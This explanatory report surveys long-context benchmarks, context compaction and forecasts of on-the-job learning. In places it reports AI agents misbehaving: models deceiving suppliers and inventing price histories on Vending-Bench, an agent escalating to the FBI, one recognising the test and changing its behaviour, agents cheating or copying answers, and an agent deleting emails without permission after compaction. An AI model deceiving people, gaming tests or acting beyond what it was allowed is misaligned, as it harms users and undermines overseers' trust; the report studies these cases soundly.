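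*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured this with 15 office-style tasks. In one, the agent has to collect exam dates from a course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of information in the simulated accounts grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The team measured that amount with a script that fetched everything an agent would need to read and counted the tokens. Each task has five random variants at each of seven lengths, which makes 525 runs per model. A program checks whether the final files and records are exactly right.

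| Model | Window (tokens) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.05M | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 200K | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
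| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5's score falls to 80% at about 37,000 tokens, according to this reference's interpolation between the tested lengths. Most of the other models score below 80% even at the shortest tested length. Some of the decline occurs because the largest environments didn't fit in several models' context windows. That can't explain the decline of Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 64% to 17% despite having a window of more than a million tokens.

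Zeng and colleagues read the runs and found several kinds of failure that were rare in short ones. Agents forgot instructions, such as to keep a file's column names. They also copied figures wrongly. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also stopped looking too soon. Tool calls levelled off once an environment reached about 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. In environments of 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash's whole session averaged only 101,000 tokens, so it probably left part of the material unread.

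A larger environment can contain more courses and exams as well as more text, so the agent has more entries to get right, and a single wrong entry fails the task. An agent that handles each entry correctly 99% of the time would complete 82% of tasks with 20 entries and 13% of tasks with 200, even if length had no effect on its accuracy per entry (this reference's own illustration). The steep fall in task completion therefore overstates how much the model's use of context got worse, although someone who delegates such work does need every entry to be right.

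A LOCA-bench score depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. When GPT-5.2 could write short programs to call its tools and return only the results it needed, its score at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, and its sessions became shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15 points from Anthropic's version of the same feature but lost 7 when it ran inside Anthropic's general agent software. The models in the table date from late 2025, before most of the improvement on 8-needle MRCR, so their scores are a poor guide to how the flagships of December 2026 would do.

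### Running a business without losing the thread

Some sessions continue long after the context window is full. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The model emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. No single step is difficult. A run of up to 2,000 messages uses about 25 million tokens, but in most experiments the model saw only the latest 30,000 at any time and had to keep notes on the rest.

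Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. One person who played for five hours ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, it assumed too early that a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closing. It then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee was still leaving its account.

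Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the context filled up and when a run went wrong, and concluded that limited memory wasn't the cause. That is a reason to doubt that larger windows alone would keep an agent from going wrong. The evidence is limited, though, because the main comparison gave every model 30,000 tokens and didn't include windows of hundreds of thousands.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. In September 2026, the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard published by Andon Labs, which makes the test, listed GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly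 four times the top score.

A bank balance on Vending-Bench reflects much more than the ability to keep track of a long history. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers, and that Opus 5.5 invented price histories. A model can therefore earn more by bargaining harder or lying more, without remembering its past orders any better. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Researchers have also built versions with online shops and a supermarket, and some of these score individual skills separately.

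Results from real shops only partly match the simulation. A shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money in its first phase in 2025. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the best models could run real vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025, but that a store and a café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 were still losing money in September.

In a newer experiment, three flagship models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little. Seventy-seven hours is a short time for a new business, so the losses are weak evidence about whether models can stay coherent over a year.

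### Learning new rules from supplied material

Retrieval tests don't measure whether a model can follow a product manual it has just read, as a new employee may have to do. They only require the model to return what it finds. To follow the manual, the model has to learn rules that weren't in its training data, keep them apart from the similar rules it already knows, and apply all the relevant ones together.

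CL-bench directly tests whether models can use new information in their input. For this benchmark, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them. Some of the material is fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country or a new programming language. Some alters real facts, and some comes from obscure or very recent sources. When the team removed the material, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so models can't rely on what they already know.

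When given the material, GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The average of ten models was 17.2%. Working out a rule from data was harder than applying a stated one. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material, and 5% to 10% with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 scored highest on the longest material, at 16.2%.

The material averages only 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000, so it fills a small part of a flagship model's context window. It is also hard to tell whether length causes the drop in performance on longer materials, because they come with different tasks, which may be harder for other reasons.

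The low scores partly reflect strict grading. Tasks average 16.6 yes-or-no requirements each, and a reply has to meet all of them. By this reference's own calculation, a model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would pass about 25% of tasks, which is close to GPT-5.1's score. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true rate per requirement could be quite different. *ContextGuard* (2026), a paper on a method for checking such replies, notes that a model can reason correctly overall and still fail because it misses a few scattered requirements.

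An example from Dou and colleagues shows why strict grading can still be justified. Gemini 3 Pro had to use a software manual to plan a drone delivery of hazardous goods. It correctly refused to use a command that didn't exist, but it left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and the drone's number, so its mostly correct plan would be illegal to fly.

Better ways of selecting and organising the text may not solve the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found that they did little better than giving the model all the material. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the material, usually to an explicit statement, so most of the information was there and the models failed to apply it.

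Other tests let the model learn from its own experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has 301 tasks in six sequences and rewards systems that use what they learned earlier. Epoch AI has models learn a card game over eight practice rounds before two scored ones. For most models, it compacts the context at 250,000 tokens by replacing earlier text with a summary, so the scores depend on both how well the summary preserves the lessons and how well the model uses them.

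### Noticing what is missing, outdated or relevant

There is much less evidence about several other kinds of work. None of it measures accuracy on the same task at a range of lengths, so we can't use it to estimate growth.

One task the benchmarks miss is noticing that something is absent, such as a limit on liability in a contract. Most retrieval tests plant the answer in the text, and a model can stop as soon as it finds it. To establish that a clause is missing, the model has to check everywhere the clause could be, and there is no text for its attention to match. In one LOCA-bench failure, an agent had to list every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified and stopped, leaving the list empty. This single case doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

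The evidence is better for reconciling documents that conflict. An email may overrule a signed plan, and a later email may restore it, so the model has to decide which version is in force. Retrieval tests usually avoid such conflicts because they need one clear answer. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, includes them in 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, edit histories and activity logs. In one, a book club changes the date and venue of a dinner several times, and the model has to work out the final plan, who is coming and whether the plan suits everyone.

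The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of these tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Models often mixed up the people in group chats. The inputs average 19,400 tokens, and success was not strongly related to length, so longer effective context would probably not fix most failures. The test mixes several difficulties and grades as strictly as CL-bench, so the score doesn't isolate how well models handle conflicting documents.

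Judging what is relevant without being told the question is even harder to test. A lawyer who reads a client's archive may notice a damaging email that nobody asked about. MRCR doesn't test this, because its final request describes the passage to find. nrehiew divides a long-context task into two stages, deciding which parts matter and then doing the work, and argues that a good test should make both difficult. His harder LongCodeEdit partly does this, because the model isn't told what kind of fault to look for. It is still told that there is exactly one, while the lawyer doesn't know how many problems the archive contains.

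Writing a long, consistent document is hard because of the output rather than the input. A 300-page technical manual has to use the same names and figures throughout. If it has 100 sections, 4,950 pairs of sections could contradict each other. In MRCR the model copies one passage, and in LongCodeEdit it repairs one function, so it has little room to contradict itself in either. The vibration figure that changed from 1.61 to 2.46 in LOCA-bench is a small example of this kind of error. SlopCodeBench offers broader evidence, but only for code, which, unlike prose, can be checked by running it.

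### Why realistic tests are scarce

#### Cost

Experts spent about 20 hours on each set of material in CL-bench, including its tasks, or roughly 10,000 hours in total. CL-bench Life took 13 hours for each of its 405 tasks, or more than 5,000 hours (both totals are this reference's calculations). A program can generate MRCR conversations of any length with almost no human work.

Running the tests is expensive too. Asking GPT-6 Astra one question about each of 100 inputs of 922,000 tokens would cost about $1,840 at its list price, not counting output. Testing several shorter lengths or repeating trials would add to that. In February 2026, the leading entries on Letta's *Context-Bench*, which tests agents on finding information in files, had listed costs of $39 to $620 per model. Zeng and colleagues tried only one way of managing context with Claude Opus 4.5 in their main comparison because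 the model cost so much to run.

High costs lead to small samples. With 75 runs at each length, a LOCA-bench score near 39% has a standard error of at least 5 to 6 points, so GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 at 128,000 tokens could easily be due to chance (again this reference's own calculation).

#### Private data

The most useful long documents are often confidential. Companies don't publish their internal codebases, law firms can't release case files, and few people would share a year of their email. Test makers therefore use substitutes. CL-bench Life draws partly on private sources, with sensitive details removed, while LOCA-bench uses templates to simulate email accounts and databases. Templates can produce any amount of material, but the clutter may be more regular than in a real inbox.

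#### Text that models have already seen

Public documents avoid confidentiality problems, but they may be in a model's training data, which would let it answer from memory. For this reason, Epoch AI left out collections such as all of Wikipedia when it chose documents to illustrate different input lengths. It included the code of PyTorch, a public software library, only as a stand-in for private codebases of similar size.

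Once a test is published, even an original one, models can learn about it before they take it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper how the simulation sets demand. It suspected that suppliers and complaints were traps, ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Knowing about the test seems to have hurt its score, though we can't tell from the report how it would have scored otherwise.

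Agents can also look up answers. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* leaves five tasks out of the score for a software engineering test because agents repeatedly copied fixes from newer published versions of the software.

#### Answers that need an expert

A program can check whether a poem matches the original but not whether a legal opinion is sound, so CL-bench uses GPT-5.1 to grade replies against the experts' requirements. When people checked 100 of GPT-5.1's judgements, they agreed with more than 90% of them.

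That is good agreement, but grading errors can still distort scores when few replies pass. If a model truly solves 20% of tasks and the grader misjudges 10% of both good and bad replies, the measured score would be 26% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%), and gaps between models would shrink by a fifth (this reference's own illustration). LOCA-bench avoids this problem by checking files and databases, but that restricts it to tasks with one correct final state.

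It is also hard to know what score to expect from a person. Dou and colleagues have no human results for CL-bench. The experts who wrote the material already know the answers, and people without their training may not understand it. A solve rate of 24% could be far below what a competent professional would achieve on a first attempt, or fairly close to it.

### Could simple tests still track real usefulness?

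A simple test can be a useful guide even if nobody needs the task itself. A model that can't find the right passage can't reconcile it with another, so better retrieval should help with much of the work described above. Simple tests are also practical to repeat at many lengths on every new model, which is necessary to measure a trend.

Some of the evidence supports this. In ATLAS, the 26-model comparison, scores on synthetic tasks were a useful but rough guide to scores on applied ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest published score on 8-needle MRCR and also led Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026. On CL-bench, the models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the material less often. Dou and colleagues conclude that learning from context requires handling long inputs and following instructions, but that these two abilities are not enough.

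MRCR scores can be a poor guide to performance on other long-context tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than its predecessor on 8-needle MRCR, yet it ranked third on Vending-Bench 2 five months after its release. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 100% on 4-needle MRCR, but its solve rate on CL-bench was 5.6 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.2 lost track of chains of cause and effect in long material and broke the material's stated rules.

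Even where scores on MRCR and realistic tasks rise together, the cause may be general improvement rather than better use of long inputs. Newer models are also better at reasoning, coding and following instructions, and any of these could raise both MRCR scores and profits on a vending-machine task. A fairer check would compare models that do equally well on short versions of a realistic task but differ on MRCR, then lengthen the task. If the models with higher MRCR scores lost less accuracy, MRCR would be measuring something that matters for real work.

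## What do forecasts based on longer contexts assume?

Epoch AI used its growth estimates in an essay arguing that a model that kept months of work in its context could learn a job while doing it, without retraining. Researchers call this continual learning. Today's models can pick up a house style or a notation within a session but lose it when the session ends, so *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares them to people with amnesia.

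With a long enough context, the session wouldn't have to end, so the model's mistakes and the corrections it received would remain available to guide its later work. Epoch AI thought this could happen soon even if context windows and models' use of them improved at a fraction of their earlier pace. It also expected longer contexts to help with training, because models could practise tasks that take weeks and check longer pieces of work.

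### How many tokens does a job take?

The essay gives two estimates, one for screen recordings and one for text and speech. For recordings, it assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens cover 2,000 seconds of recording, about half an hour.

For text and speech, the forecast assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours a day at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, the thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. The forecast rounds the total of 90,000 tokens up to 100,000 a day, or roughly 35 million a year.

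| Context (tokens) | Screen recording | Text and speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 35 million | 19 hours | about a year |
| 10 billion | 7.6 months | about 270 years |

The essay rounds the recording times to half an hour, six hours and eight months. The other entries were calculated for this report from the same assumptions.

The eight-month figure assumes continuous recording, day and night. At eight hours a day and 250 days a year, 10 billion tokens would cover nearly three years of work. The sampling rate matters even more. With one screenshot every ten seconds, a million tokens would last 11 hours. The three-year and 11-hour figures are again this reference's own calculations. Epoch AI notes that screens full of text may need more than 250 tokens each, which would shorten all the recording times.

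A year of text and speech takes up as many tokens as 19 hours of recording, so the forecast depends heavily on whether text is enough. If it is, the 10-million-token windows already available hold more than three months of work. A job that depends on watching someone edit a video may need far more tokens.

### Windows, accuracy and cost

A flagship model's window would have to grow 35-fold to hold a year of text and speech. That would take about a year if windows grew 30-fold a year, or three and a half years if they grew 2.8-fold a year, the average for OpenAI's longest window since June 2023. Reaching 10 billion tokens would take 2.7 years at the faster rate or nine years at the slower one (this reference's own calculations). Even the slower rate may be optimistic, since flagship windows have stayed near 1 million tokens.

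Models would also have to use all that text well. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR score shows that a model can find the right passage in up to a million tokens. But a worker also has to apply what they have learned, and models did much worse at that on CL-bench and LOCA-bench, even with far shorter inputs. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem, citing the failed runs on Vending-Bench and users who start a new chat because a model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes.

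The essay names cost as one of the two main bottlenecks. Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. NVIDIA estimates that full attention takes a million times as long for the 10-millionth token as for the 10th.

Memory and price would be problems too. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B needs half a megabyte of memory per token. At that rate, a year of text and speech, or about 35 million tokens, would fill about 220 H100 chips for a single user, and 10 billion tokens would fill about 64,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, a request with the year's 35 million tokens would cost $280. If the provider had cached all of them and charged a twentieth of the price, each request would still cost $14, and an agent that made 200 requests in a day would cost $2,800. These are this reference's own extrapolations.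 Sparse attention and smaller caches could reduce both memory use and price considerably.

The other bottleneck is slower research. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown as saying that experiments are much harder to repeat and improve when a model takes hours to respond. A team whose experiments each last three weeks can run only 17 one after another in a year, no matter how many it runs in parallel. Epoch AI didn't consider either bottleneck insurmountable. It added that employers would need to record much more of their work in a form that models can read.

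### Can context replace training?

Even a cheap, accurate window of 35 million tokens might not let a model learn a job. Unlike training, reading does not change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text.

In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that real understanding has to be in the weights. He imagines a model trained only on text with no trace of linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

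His reason is that the concepts build on each other. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrices and matrix multiplication. A model must work all this out in a fixed number of layers before it writes the next token, and then it starts again with the same weights. He thinks taking notes wouldn't help, because the notes are more text that the model doesn't understand. A human student can understand her notes because her brain has changed since she wrote them.

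A commenter replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing out its reasoning. Once it has worked out an idea, it can write an explanation that its early layers can absorb quickly the next time, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations. The commenter agreed that current models would probably fail the linear algebra test but thought later ones might pass.

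Nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' view that models had not produced useful new concepts. Since then, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. This shows that models can extend mathematics they were trained on, but it doesn't test whether they can learn an unfamiliar field from their context.

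Most jobs don't require anything like learning linear algebra from scratch. A new video editor mainly has to learn one audience's tastes and one employer's habits, and a trained model already has the concepts to describe them. Byrnes's argument is more worrying for unusual work, such as his example of maintaining a company's private codebase with its own layers of interrelated ideas.

### Who expects this route to work?

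Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that nothing prevents longer contexts from working. He said developers have to train models at greater lengths and find room to store the KV cache. He called this "an engineering and inference problem" rather than a research problem. He thought continual learning had a good chance of being solved within a year or two, and that longer context was one of several possible ways to do it.

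His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that context windows had hardly grown in about two years and that people found models got worse with a full window. Amodei replied that this decline can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with a long one. His explanation fits An and colleagues' finding that models handle rarely trained distances badly, although the models they studied were small.

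Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected that more context, smart retrieval and several models working together would produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. He predicted better management of users' information in 2026 and adaptation that feels rapid in 2027. Developers released tools for managing users' information in 2026, but it is too early to judge his prediction for 2027.

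In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that a text summary can't capture the experience people build up in a job. He compares relying on one to teaching someone the saxophone through written notes. In December 2025, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

Others expect progress to come from changing the model's weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far too complex for any fixed model, so an agent has to keep updating itself from experience. Some methods combine both approaches. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes pointed to Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, which converts a document directly into a small adjustment to a model's weights.

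The disagreement matters less if most work doesn't require learning on the job. Amodei said coding agents do well without it, because they can read in the codebase what a new employee would take months to learn. Patel answered that few other jobs have such a complete written record.

### Managing memory instead of enlarging the window

While the context windows of flagship models stayed the same size, developers increasingly had systems manage their own memory. A system here means a model plus the software around it. The software determines what the model sees at each step, so a task can continue long after its full history stops fitting in the window.

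#### Compaction

The most common method is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a new context with that summary.

*KVMem* (2026) shows that a summary can't keep everything. Because a summary is shorter than the original, two different histories can produce the same one, and nobody can then use it to answer a later question that depends on the difference between them. According to Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, exact numbers and exceptions to rules are lost first. For example, a summary may record that a drug acts on several proteins but leave out the doses that show which ones it targets effectively.

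These losses can have little effect on benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, with the context compacted at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about 1 million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.4 held up even after 16 or more compactions in one run. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 60% on reproducing papers with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but 38% at 160,000.

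However, the agents did lose instructions. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out about one of them on average, and by the tenth about two were missing, even though the software prompted the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

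Salle and colleagues think the scores stayed high because these tasks suit compaction. The goal never changes and the agent's work is saved in files, so it can reread most of what it needs. But a rule that appears only in the conversation is lost once a summary leaves it out. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% about how to work and 37% about what to leave alone. This supports Patel's point that coding has an unusually good written record.

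In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the missing instruction wasn't the only cause.

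Across Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions. Differences between the tests could explain much of the gap, since Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and usually placed a single instruction at the start of a long, unrelated history. They also tested a fairly simple remedy, a separate program that extracted the user's standing instructions and attached them to each summary, which kept more than 90% of them.

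#### Notes and searchable history

OpenAI introduced another approach in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for details missing from its notes, such as a requirement or a test result.

A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, describes a feature that limits the size of the active context with a token budget. When the model needs more room, it opens a new context and continues from its notes and the saved history. The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, though OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

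Keeping the original text is an important difference from older designs. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes systems that treat the window like a computer's main memory and an outside store like its disk. If the store contains only summaries, any detail they omit is lost. If it contains searchable originals, the model can recover the detail, but only if it detects that a search is needed.

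OpenAI's announcement gives no scores with and without the new feature. In the closest published test, Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the model where to find it. This didn't improve the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on reproducing papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 38% to about 24%. Those models may not have been trained to use such a file. *When Memories Get Good* proposes rewarding models during training for writing short notes that they can later understand, but its author hadn't tested the idea.

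Codex can also carry preferences and known pitfalls from one task to another. This is closer to on-the-job learning, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises users to keep rules that must always apply in separate files instead of relying on this feature.

#### Recursive Language Models

The largest measured gains come from a method in which a model calls itself, or a smaller model, on pieces of the input. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a programming session. The main model starts with only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to search or divide it. That code can send each piece to a model and save the answers in other variables. Only short extracts return to the main model's window, so neither the input nor the intermediate results have to fit there.

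Suppose the question is whether complaints outnumber compliments in 5,000 messages. The code could send the messages to a model in 100 batches of 50, store the label for each message and count the labels. No single call would have to process more than 50 messages.

Zhang and colleagues compared several systems built on GPT-5, which accepted up to 272,000 tokens of input:

| System | Questions about code | Research questions | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
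|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input length (tokens)* | *23K–4.2M* | *6M–11M* | *131K* | *32K* |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| With compaction | 58.0% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 0.1% |
| Coding agent, input saved as a file | 64.0% | 94.0% | 52.0% | 4.8% |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0% | 91.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0% | 92.0% | 58.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 on its own scored zero on the research questions because the inputs didn't fit in its context window. The ordinary coding agent scored slightly higher on these questions than the recursive systems did, so most of the gain over GPT-5 on its own comes from storing the input outside the window.

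OOLONG-Pairs provides the clearest evidence that recursion helps. Its questions are about pairs of entries, and a list of 1,000 entries contains nearly 500,000 pairs. The inputs filled only about an eighth of GPT-5's limit, yet the model scored almost zero until it could divide up the work. Once separate calls have labelled the entries, ordinary code can go through the pairs, which probably explains much of the improvement.

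The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries. Recursion also depends on the model's programming skill. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, three levels of calls scored 32% on OOLONG, below the 36% the model scored on its own. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to code errors that spread to the lower levels. With GPT-5 and one level of calls, a research question cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read the whole input would cost $1.50 to $2.75. But some runs cost far more than the typical one, and the test software was slow because it made calls one at a time.

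### Measuring the system

The context window and the 80% length both describe a model reading one input in a single request, so neither would have predicted these results. GPT-5 had the same window and weights in every row of the table, but its score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1% to 76%. On the research questions, the system handled inputs 22 to 40 times as long as the model could accept (this reference's calculation).

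A system could still learn on the job if context windows stopped growing, because it could keep its experience outside the window. But fast growth in the 80% length doesn't show that such learning is near, because a model that can find every passage in its context may still lose an instruction when the software compacts that context.

The same change affects what an MRCR score means. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work recursively on 2-needle conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and its gains carried over to 8-needle conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. A score from such a system is weak evidence of how well the model itself reads a long input. Anyone who publishes a score therefore needs to state whether the model answered directly or could use code, search and further model calls.

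A system could have its own effective length, defined as the largest total amount of material or history with which it still completes a task to a stated standard. That length would depend on the task, as it does for a model. It would also depend on how much the system may spend, so a fair comparison would fix a budget or report the cost alongside the score. Salle and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether the system still follows the user's rules at the end, since the task score can stay the same when rules are lost.

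When a developer releases a new model and new memory software together, a higher score doesn't show which one helped. Testing the old and new models with each version of the software would separate the two effects.

Testing on-the-job learning also requires comparing two identical systems, where testers erase one system's memory before each task. If both do the same 100 related tasks for one employer, and the system that keeps its memory does better on the last ten, it has learned from experience. Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench and Epoch AI's card game are early steps toward such a test, but neither covers anything close to the months of work in the forecast.
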